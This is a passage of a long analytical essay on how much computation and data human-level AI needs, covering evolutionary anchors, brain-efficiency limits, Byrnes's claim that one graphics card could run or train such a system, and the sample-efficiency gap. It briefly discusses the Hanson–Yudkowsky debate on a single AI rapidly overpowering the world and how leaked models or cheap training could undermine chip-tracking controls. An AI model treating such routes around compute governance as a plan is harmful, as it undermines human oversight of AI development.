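A rerun of evolution would need more than 10^41 FLOP if evolution produced intelligence on Earth only by luck. Shulman and Bostrom point out that human existence cannot rule this out, because of an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, every civilisation would find that it had evolved, because nobody would exist on the other planets to notice the failure.

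How much the effect weakens the evidence depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand are created. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, someone who finds that they exist should think the thousand-person outcome a hundred times as likely, because it contains a hundred times as many people. By the same logic, human existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily. But the assumption also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to the universe containing infinitely many observers should become nearly certain that it does. Many people find it suspicious that their own existence could support such a strong conclusion.

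Under the rival view, the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers. Their existence is then no evidence of how the coin landed, since somebody would exist either way. Anyone who takes this view needs evidence that the selection effect does not distort, and Shulman and Bostrom found two kinds.

In convergent evolution, separate lineages arrive at the same ability. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a small worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us, as did crows and elephants. Our existence guarantees that these abilities evolved in our own line, but not that they evolved in any other. They appeared in other lineages anyway, so they are probably not very hard to evolve once simple nervous systems exist. But nervous systems may have evolved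 only by luck, and an octopus's brain may work in a way that could never develop into a human one.

The other kind of evidence is timing. Suppose burglars have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and some of the locks would normally take far longer than that. Those who succeed will spend about the same time on each hard lock, on average, and have about that much time left at the end. The Earth would probably have stayed habitable for about another billion years after people appeared. A gap that long suggests that intelligence required only a few "hard steps", steps that would each normally take longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. If there were seven, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth did. Under this model, probably no more than one hard step came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, about 6 million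 years ago.

Together these findings make it less likely that the step from simple nervous systems to human brains was extremely improbable. Luck at an earlier stage, such as the origin of cells, would not add much to the computing that AI needs, because engineers do not need to reinvent cells. Ege Erdil, a researcher cited by Ahuja and Schmidt, estimates that selection effects could add up to six orders of magnitude to Cotra's figure, raising it to 10^47. So 10^41 is only a rough upper estimate.

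### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thinks such estimates are useless for forecasting. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that brains and computers use resources too differently for the totals to be comparable. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that comparing computation seems more sensible than comparing power only because people know less about how brains and future AI systems use computation.

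Yudkowsky also says that the evolutionary figure was always going to be too high. It was appealing because it required no understanding of how to design a mind, but researchers' understanding keeps growing. The computing needed therefore depends on what engineers know at the time and cannot be derived from biology.

Cotra anticipated some of this. Her report gave the evolutionary estimate only a 10% weight and used it as an upper limit, with the true requirement probably many orders of magnitude lower. It also assumed that every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computing needed. Yudkowsky has his imaginary Open Philanthropy raise this assumption, and he replies that the same rule would have failed in the past. By his calculation, it implies that 2006 techniques could have matched any 2021 deep-learning result with about 50 times as much computing, which he finds absurd.

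That reply is a good reason to doubt any single rate of algorithmic progress, since the advantage of a new method often grows with scale. It is a weaker objection to the upper limit. If 10^41 is a predictable overestimate, as Yudkowsky argues, then it is still an upper limit. Sempere, despite his objection about the environment, also thinks that rerunning evolution would very probably produce something as intelligent as people. The number cannot be used to predict a date, because the true requirement could be anywhere in the many orders of magnitude below it.

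The lifetime estimate isn't a firm upper limit either, because it leaves out what evolution built into the newborn brain. Scott Alexander points out in *Biological Anchors*, his review of the dispute, that human designers might do better than evolution's blind search, but they might also do worse, since many biological processes are still beyond human technology.

### Below the brain

Yudkowsky is confident that a well-designed system could match a person with fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in a moment, such as recognising a face, can involve only about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A computer can do a billion steps in sequence each second, so it can use methods that a brain is too slow for. One fast machine can also simulate many slow ones by taking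 turns among them, but the reverse isn't always possible. The argument makes it likely that a computer could use fewer operations than the brain, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many fewer.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates in two stages how far better software could raise effective compute. The research group published the piece as a rough note and said it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

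The first stage goes from a future AI model down to the brain. In March 2025, Forethought extrapolated from the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and assumed that a model it called GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train. This figure is a guess, not a measurement of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime. If the model's computation were as useful as a person's, its training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

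The second stage is to exceed the brain's efficiency. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and much of what they take in teaches them little. The brain also gets too little training for its size. Its algorithms can probably be improved too, since evolution found them by blind search under biological constraints, and some people learn far better than others despite having similar brains. Davidson and Houlden estimate that better data and algorithms could together add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Including the five from the first stage, the total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12, or a trillionfold improvement.

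The estimate for the first stage now looks too large. For the 2026 Claude models trained with under 10^26 FLOP, this stage is at most about two orders of magnitude. Adding the same 4 to 10 orders of magnitude gives a total of 6 to 12. At the midpoint of 9, the remaining gap would be a billionfold, a thousand times smaller than Forethought's estimate.

The new sum rests on several assumptions:

- **The brain does about 10^15 FLOP/s.** Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17, the first stage could be anything from zero to four orders of magnitude.
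- **A finished model is about as useful as a person.** If it is less useful, the gap is larger, and if it is more useful, the gap is smaller.
- **Claude models are typical.** The limit of 10^26 comes from one company, covers most of its models rather than all of them, and may not hold for its competitors.
- **The second stage is unchanged.** It starts from the brain, so the size of AI training runs does not affect it.

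Forethought's estimate of the total could still be right despite the lower figure. If better software is why 2026 models needed 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^29, developers have already made three of the 12 orders of magnitude of progress.

The second stage contributes most of the new total and has the weakest support. Taken literally, it implies that a human-level system could learn what it needs with 10^14 to 10^20 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does 10^20 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^14 in a tenth of a second. A tenth of a second of brain computation seems very unlikely to replace 32 years of learning, however good the data. Forethought's note is about how much more capable systems could become with a given amount of computing, and it does not claim that human-level learning could take so little. The same gains might not be available to someone trying to reach human level with as little computing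 as possible.

One commenter on Forethought's series accepted its limit on chip production, which is based on the Sun's known energy output, but considered its software limit far more speculative. Jacob Cannell had already argued against large gains from software in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He thinks the basic method of intelligence is fairly simple, and that once a system uses it properly, its intelligence depends on how much compute goes into training. He estimated that the brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over 30 years, and noted that neural networks trained with that much compute already had much, but not all, of human intelligence. He therefore expected human-level AI to need about as much training compute as GPT-4, and anything far beyond human level to need far more. If he is right, there is little room for a further reduction of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude in the compute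 needed.

### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computing uses, but not on the number of operations that intelligence needs. To erase a bit, a computer resets a memory cell to a fixed state, whatever it held before. Physical laws don't destroy information, so the lost bit has to pass into the surroundings as heat. Erasing a bit therefore produces at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

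Forethought uses this to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases at least 8. Allowing for intermediate steps brings the total to about 10 erasures per FLOP, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so the limit is about 3 million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

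Chips of the current kind could not get that far. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that their energy efficiency could improve only about 200-fold. But Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy than the limit, though nobody has built a practical one.

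These gains are separate from the software gains. Better chips reduce the energy each FLOP uses, but they don't change how many FLOP a task needs.

### Is the brain close to the limit?

The same arithmetic suggests that the brain is very wasteful. At 20 watts and 10 erasures per FLOP, a computer at Landauer's limit could do about 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly 600,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Yudkowsky's essay gives a similar figure, half a million. He attributes the gap to the thousands of ions that a neuron has to pump back across its membrane after each spike. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit and is probably very far from the limit, although some other biological processes come close to it.

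Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the practical limit of efficiency for its size.

Cannell begins with reliability. At Landauer's minimum, random heat would flip a bit half the time unless the computer ran infinitely slowly. He allows about one electronvolt for a fast and reliable bit, more than 50 times the minimum.

He then estimates the energy needed to move information. Most of the brain's volume is wiring, and he assumes that a signal needs a minimum amount of energy for every nanometre it travels. This gives a total of between 0.1 and 1 watt for all the brain's wiring.

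Most of the disagreement is about the last part, synapses. Cannell thinks a synapse multiplies the incoming signal by a stored weight, with up to 8 bits of precision, rather than just passing on a bit. In his account, it does this by letting charged particles through, and because each particle behaves randomly, a precise result takes about 100,000 of them. At a tenth of an electronvolt per particle, one multiplication takes about 1.6 × 10^−15 joules. The brain's 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second would then need roughly 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, which leaves little room for improvement.

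Critics disputed each part of Cannell's argument. The energy needed to hold a bit steady doesn't all have to turn into heat when the bit changes, so reliability need not take as much energy as Cannell says. A wire's energy use depends on its voltage and material, so a different wire could carry the same signal with much less energy. And a synapse may need 100,000 particles to multiply in the way it does, but a computer could get the same answer by another method. The last objection is the most important because it means Cannell may have shown only that the brain carries out its own method of computing efficiently.

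Cannell answers that digital circuits for low-precision multiplication use at least as much energy and take up far more space. He also argues that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, he would expect chips to overtake it easily, yet chipmakers are running out of ways to shrink transistors while the brain is still ahead. This is good evidence about conventional chips but much weaker evidence about designs that nobody has built yet. The two sides nearly agree about conventional chips. Cannell thinks graphics processors are one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits, which is close to the estimate that Forethought cites.

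Even if Cannell is right about energy, his conclusion wouldn't establish how much computing intelligence needs. *Brain Efficiency* says it does not directly address software efficiency, meaning how well the brain's learned algorithms suit the tasks that matter. A brain could use the least energy physically possible for each operation and still perform a thousand times more operations than necessary.

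Energy may not limit AI much. Commenters on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that an AI system doesn't have to fit in a skull or run on food, so its builders could make it the size of a factory and give it a power station. Cannell allows a kilowatt for each brain-sized agent, which would cost only one or two thousand dollars a year at ordinary electricity prices. According to one commenter, Cannell accepted that energy would not tightly constrain the first human-level systems, though he expected it to become a larger share of their cost over time.

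## The argument that one graphics card would be enough

Some researchers think the world already has far more hardware than human-level AI needs and lacks only the right algorithm. The best-known version of this view is that a trained system might run on one graphics card, even if training it took a data centre. Steven Byrnes argued for this in 2023, and in 2025 he made the much stronger guess that one card could also do the training.

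### Yudkowsky and Hanson on old computers

In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began on a blog in 2008 and continued in person in 2011, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bolder claim about the computing needed to run human-level AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Their main question was whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson saw a chance of under 1% that one hand-written program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%.

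In 1988, Hans Moravec forecast that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the brain. In a comment under Hanson's post of 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky said he thought Moravec had predicted the growth of hardware well but had overestimated how much computing a mind needs. He suspected that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop of the time, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", because evolution had designed the brain poorly and its slow neurons forced it to use wasteful methods. He added that the estimate had "no real numbers behind it".

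He later told the researcher Richard Ngo that a superintelligence could probably fit a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought human engineers might get close to doing it on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes, who quotes the conversation in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, knew of no written argument for either claim. He doubted the claim about the 286 because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which is probably too little to hold what a person knows.

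Hanson expected progress to come from accumulated knowledge, many small innovations and cheaper computing. He wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI came when hardware was cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution as evidence that better design can greatly increase ability. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, yet people can do vastly more than other primates. Hanson replied that people surpassed chimpanzees by accumulating culture, which doesn't require a much better brain design.

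A later review of their predictions, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, concludes that Hanson was right about computing. AlexNet succeeded in 2012 largely because its makers ran it on graphics processors, which let them build a much bigger network. The computation used in training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. The review sides with Yudkowsky on other points, including Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that he had dismissed and Hanson considered promising. One reader disputed the conclusion about computing, because newer small models sometimes match older ones ten times their size.

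This record is good evidence about how researchers make progress, which so far has taken a great deal of hardware. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's guess that a 1996 desktop would be enough for human-level AI. His guess was about the best program that could ever exist, and fifteen years of research can hardly test that. For the same reason, the guess is of little use in forecasting what anyone will build soon.

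### Running a mind on a gaming computer

Byrnes chose a more recent machine and gave numbers. His example is a gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a card that he rates at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He starts from Joseph Carlsmith's count of the signals that cross the brain's synapses and chooses a low value at each step:

1. The brain has about 10^14 synapses. Byrnes thinks the alternative figure of 10^15 wrongly treats all neurons as if they had the thousands of connections typical of large cells in the cortex.
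2. An average neuron fires closer to 0.1 times a second than once a second. He allows for 10^13 to 10^14 signals crossing synapses each second.
3. One FLOP per signal is enough. In one account that he finds plausible, much of what a neuron's branches do amounts to simple logical operations, which would take even less.
4. His rough factor of 100 for not having to imitate the brain's cells lowers the total further.

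He concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit, which is roughly the card's speed. The factor of 100 isn't essential, since the first three steps already bring the total down to that speed. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the job would take about 12 cards.

Other forecasters expected a much higher requirement. In January 2023, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-parity system five years after the first one appeared. That is the speed of about 3,600 such cards. Byrnes suggested that these forecasters might have had a different system in mind. His standard was the ability to invent new science, while the Metaculus question set a lower standard that a huge and inefficient language model might be able to meet.

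The other half of his argument was about memory. He estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes, which the card could read through 100 times a second. He doubts that a mind would need to read all of its memory that often. People often need a hint before an old memory comes back, which suggests that the brain doesn't search everything it knows for each thought.

In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. One raised his limit on what a brain stores from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books might compress to about 3 gigabytes, but Peek could also memorise phone books, which compress less well. Byrnes kept his probability at 75% because he had already allowed for errors of that kind. But the 4090 in his example has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind that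 needed all 100 would have to keep most of its knowledge in the computer's slower main memory.

The other correction was that Byrnes had not distinguished the useful information in a brain from the spare capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, until the evidence favours one. That would explain why developers often get better results by training a large model and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. It also makes it more plausible that one card could run a human-level system than that it could train one. Byrnes thinks such a system would have to keep learning while it works, but he guesses that it would need the spare capacity less than 1% of the time.

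His greatest doubt was that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain several orders of magnitude of computation, and make up for it by using much more computing power. Human-level AI would then first run on large machines, and might need them for years.

### Whether memory would be the bottleneck

Cannell objects that the card's rated speed is the wrong figure to compare with the brain. A graphics card reaches that speed only when it multiplies large matrices with few zeros, and the brain's connections are sparse. A full matrix of them would have at least 10^15 entries, mostly zeros. Processing every entry 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1,200 times what Byrnes's card can do.

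A program could store only the connections that exist, but memory bandwidth would then limit its speed. When the card runs a single mind, it uses each connection about once per fetch, so 10^14 operations a second require reading about 10^14 bytes a second. The 4090 can read 10^12 bytes a second, so by this reckoning one mind with 10^14 synapses needs the bandwidth of 100 cards. Storing one byte for each synapse would take about 4,000 cards.

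Byrnes replied that the brain has far more synapses than it needs to store what it knows, so a program could hold the same knowledge compactly. Cannell answered that compact storage requires more computation. When a small neural network stores a three-dimensional scene, for example, the computer has to use every parameter to work out a single point. With a larger data structure, it can look up only the few entries it needs. On this view, the brain uses extra synapses to reduce computation.

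To test this, Byrnes compared the brain with GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the brain's language areas run at 10^13 FLOP/s and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, the thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP, ten times as much, which is the opposite of what Cannell's explanation predicts. Cannell put GPT-3's figure closer to 8 × 10^11 and considered the two totals equal within the uncertainty. He added that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much data. The comparison also assumes that a pass through GPT-3 is worth about as much as a human thought, so it is weak evidence.

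The bandwidth objection is strongest against a lone computer in someone's home, because a data centre can fetch each weight once and use it for many copies of the same mind. By Cannell's figures, one card per mind is realistic for a company running a thousand minds, but someone running a single mind would need a hundred cards.

### Training on one card

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) extends the claim to training. He guesses that a human-level system could start from random settings and learn everything it needs on "something like one consumer gaming GPU". He bases the guess on his views about how the brain works and does not try to prove it in the essay.

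His argument begins with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes believes that all of them run more or less the same learning algorithm. The algorithm has to be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome, and very general, because people invented farming, computers and rockets with the brain that evolved on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the six layers do, but none has led to a program of much practical use. If Byrnes is right, the cortex runs a far better learning algorithm than any that people know how to write.

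Byrnes argues that language models are a different kind of algorithm. They get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which quickly brings them up to what people already know, but he expected it not to take them much further. Children can go beyond what they hear. In Nicaragua, for example, deaf children who had grown up without a grammatical language created one of their own. Byrnes also points out that different algorithms improve at different rates as they get more computation, so the amount of computation today's language models use may be a poor guide to what a new method would need.

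Part of this argument now looks wrong. Systems built on language models have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so imitation has not confined them to existing knowledge, at least in mathematics. But Byrnes set a much harder test: an AI would have to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. The best AI agents still fail more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so his premise that something important is missing could still be right.

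His figures for training fit a small cluster much better than a single card. He expects the new method to need a thousandth of the computation that developers were using in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that would take a 4090 more than seven years at the speed he assumes, though he says in a footnote that training on one card might take "many months". He adds that researchers would more likely use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. Ten of those could do the 2 × 10^22 FLOP in a little over three weeks, close to his estimate of a couple of weeks.

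If a card is only just fast enough to run a mind at human speed, giving that mind 20 years of experience takes 20 years. Byrnes assumes that training would go at least 100 times faster than a human upbringing, through faster thinking, copies that learn in parallel and less wasted time. Faster thinking and parallel copies both need spare computing power, which one card has only if running a mind takes far less than 10^14 FLOP/s. So the claim about training depends on savings like the unexplained factor of 100, but the claim about running a mind does not.

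Byrnes noticed a related puzzle in 2023. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Carl Shulman explains the gap by saying that a network as large as the brain would ideally train for millions of years, but people don't live that long. In that case, biology keeps childhood short, and its shortness is not evidence that the brain's algorithm needs little computation. Byrnes thinks this is probably part of the explanation but doubts that it is most of it.

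### Why nobody has found the algorithm

Paul Christiano has long argued that large, sudden jumps are rare in valuable technologies, because someone usually finds a worse version first. By this reasoning, companies spending billions on AI should already have found any vastly better way to build it. Byrnes concedes that such jumps are rare, but gives a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. People may take a very long time to find an idea that looks simple afterwards.

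His main answer is that the cortex proves such an algorithm exists. The cortex does prove that some physical system learns what people learn, but not that the method is simple or would run efficiently on a graphics card. A better reply to Christiano may be that, until recently, few groups could have afforded to test a brain-like method at full scale even if they had thought of one. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps about a human lifetime of computation, cost $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 five years later.

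Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more detailed objection in the comments. He expects early versions of any new method to be inefficient and to work first on very large clusters, perhaps in combination with language models. He argues that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He thinks that getting from a thousand times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient would take time. He cites programs that learned Go by playing themselves, which he estimates needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best players.

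Another commenter supported him by arguing that natural selection keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so each part of the brain's algorithm should be useful before the rest is in place. Byrnes answered that an incomplete version might work but do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would pay it much attention until it was almost finished. He thinks that getting from there to superintelligence would take as little as 0 to 30 person-years of work.

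Greenblatt objects mostly to the order of events. He accepts that training on one card may become possible, but only after larger machines have reached the same level. A further comment gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI.

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) rejects the training claim more directly. It argues that people learn from little data mainly because they start with much built-in and acquired knowledge, have very large brains and do a lot of computation on each experience. AI developers could copy most of this, but usually by using more computation. The post concludes that training a human-level system would probably take more than a thousand times the computing power of the best consumer card, though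 the finished system might run on one. This estimate is a judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

In the comments, Byrnes replied that he bases his estimate on how much computing the brain does, and that learning from little data was never his main reason for expecting training to need little computing. He also said that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds. The post's author agreed that some ideas are still missing but expected them to need more computing. Both are guessing how much computing a method that nobody has would need, and Byrnes's guess requires that method to need much less than anything that works today.

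### Whether brute force could replace the missing method

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has argued that engineers may not need to understand how the brain works to match it. The first aeroplanes flew when people still understood little about how birds fly. They lacked the intricacy and efficiency of birds, but their engines had become powerful enough for their weight. Kokotajlo suggests that in AI, the size of the network and the length of its training may matter most, and that with enough of both, a crude design could do what the brain does.

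Kokotajlo's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI must wait until neuroscientists understand the brain. It doesn't support the claim that one graphics card would be enough, because making up for a crude design takes more computing. The argument is also less certain for minds than for aircraft, because engineers could measure how much power a given weight needed to get off the ground, but nobody knows how much size and training would be enough for human-level AI, or whether other quantities matter just as much.

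### What one card can do in 2026

A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold about 48 billion parameters at four bits each, minus the room it needs for working data. Open models small enough to fit can converse, translate, summarise documents and write useful programs. Like the largest systems, they cannot do the whole range of human work. They also generally stop learning when training ends, so they don't pick up a job over months as a new employee would.

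The same card could not have trained them. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the short piece of text that a model reads at one step. According to the 2026 post, leading open models now train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. At the low end of that range, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take a 4090 about 1,100 years at Byrnes's rating. Small open models therefore show that useful AI can run on one card, but they are no evidence that one card can train it.

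### What this means for rules that count chips

Some proposals for controlling AI rely on tracking large collections of chips, which works only if dangerous systems need many chips. If one card can train a human-level system, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to do it, and knowing where the big data centres are would help only slightly. Nvidia had reportedly sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023.

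If one graphics card can run a human-level system but not train one, governments could still control who trains them. That control would weaken as soon as someone leaked a trained model, because adapting a model takes much less computing than training one. If Greenblatt is right about the order of events, the rules would apply to the first human-level systems and start to fail later, as training came to need less computing.

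## How much more data machines need than people

The largest gap between machines and people is in how much data they need. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, each usually a little shorter than a word. Ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times what a person gets, and 200 trillion is about a million times.

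The gap is also large for physical skills and games. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of life before that. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then from 13,300 years of games against itself. A person can become competitive in under a year.

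A frontier model also learns far more than any one person, so a fairer test is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, says that toddlers form sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million (Wilkins 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

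Other small-data comparisons show a smaller gap. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen argues that neural networks learn roughly as well as people when both get the same small amount of data and neither has a head start. His examples include the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The size of the gap depends on the task, and the millionfold figure is at the top of a wide range.

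### What children see and hear

Words are a tiny part of what reaches a child's brain. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much visual data as there is in the text used to train a large language model. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* corrects his assumptions and extends the sum to age 12:

1. Measurements from guinea pigs suggest that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. That is about 10 bits for each fibre of the optic nerve, where LeCun assumed 80.
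2. Both eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second eye adds only about 20%.
3. A child is awake for about 2 × 10^8 seconds by age 12, which gives a total of 2.4 × 10^15 bits.
4. At about 4 bits of information per token, a collection of 40 trillion tokens holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits.

By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the model, although the model has been trained on several hundred thousand times as many words as the child has heard.

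The count treats every bit as equally useful. Branwen objects that most of what people see is repetitive and predictable, as when someone sits looking at a screen. The content of a picture usually takes only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens to represent. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory experience amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, roughly a thousandth of what a frontier model is trained on.

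Blind people provide the best evidence against the sensory explanation. Byrnes thinks vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he had not checked the figure and says people dispute how to calculate it. If he is right, people born blind receive less than a hundredth as much sensory data as others. Yet they are about as intelligent and competent, except at tasks that need sight. Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

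Branwen is more cautious, and describes deaf and blind people as much worse at language tasks but often normal at solving unfamiliar problems. The senses may therefore help people learn language, but general intelligence does not seem to depend on huge amounts of visual input.

### What evolution supplies

Some people argue that evolution has already trained the brain, so a fair comparison should count that training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a full set of trained parameters. It has about 3 billion letters, and only 1 to 2% of them code for proteins. With four possible letters, each takes two bits, so the whole genome fits in about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte for each letter.) A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes.

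The genome could still save a learner a lot of data by storing good ways to learn. Patel thinks evolution found the right settings and goals for learning, and cites Adam Marblestone's view that the goals were the more important discovery. Experiments with games give this some support. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points, and many learning programs made no progress. Agent57, which also received rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in its benchmark. A reward for novelty may take very little space to specify. Byrnes, however, doubts that innate rewards explain much of the gap.

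Lee and colleagues (2026) showed that a short program can prepare a network for language. Before giving the network any text, they trained it on patterns from cellular automata, grids in which a rule updates each cell according to its neighbours. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so the network had to work out the rule to predict what came next. After about 160 million tokens of these patterns, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network that started from scratch. It also did better than a network prepared with 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

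The result weakens the argument from the genome's size, because the program that generates the patterns is far smaller than the network it prepares. But the gain is less than twofold, and explaining the whole gap would require many more such gains.

### What people already know

Adults also bring a lifetime of learning to each new task. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps in a simple video game with platforms, ladders, keys and monsters. They removed familiar cues in different versions of the game, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks or by turning the game on its side so that gravity no longer pulled downwards.

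Removing one cue at a time slowed people down substantially. When the researchers hid the main visual cues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves. A learning program that the team tested on a smaller, related game was largely unaffected by the loss of most of these cues, because it had never relied on them.

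Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times as fast at this game. The true factor could be much larger, because even players of the hardest version knew how to steer a character and knew that objects still exist when out of sight. The experiment explains why adults learn games quickly, but it doesn't show how people acquired this knowledge from so little experience, so it doesn't explain why children need so few words to learn language.

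A reader of *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* pointed to a 2021 paper that tested the same idea by giving a program hand-written concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. The program then learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do. Byrnes replied that the program did not use deep learning, so its performance was not evidence about what deep learning can do. Another reader thought it was still evidence that people's advantage comes from what they know and not from a better way of learning.

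Patel says that even trained models with extensive prior knowledge need many examples to learn a new skill, which suggests that prior knowledge doesn't fully explain why people need less data. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, and in one common training method the model attempts every task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person can learn another programming language with far less teaching.

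Models do learn quickly from text in their input. For example, a model that reads the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool can often use the tool correctly straight away. But this learning lasts only while the text remains in the input, and making a skill permanent still takes far more practice than a person needs.

Children can also choose what to learn by exploring and asking questions, which in theory could vastly reduce the data they need. Branwen doubts that their choices are good enough to have that effect. Children watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a game more or less at random. A well-ordered education does not seem to explain their advantage either, since BabyLM entrants who presented training data in a planned order gained little.

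### Whether a bigger model would need less data

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from each token, so a brain-sized model might need much less text. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute, makes it possible to estimate how much less. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

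L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

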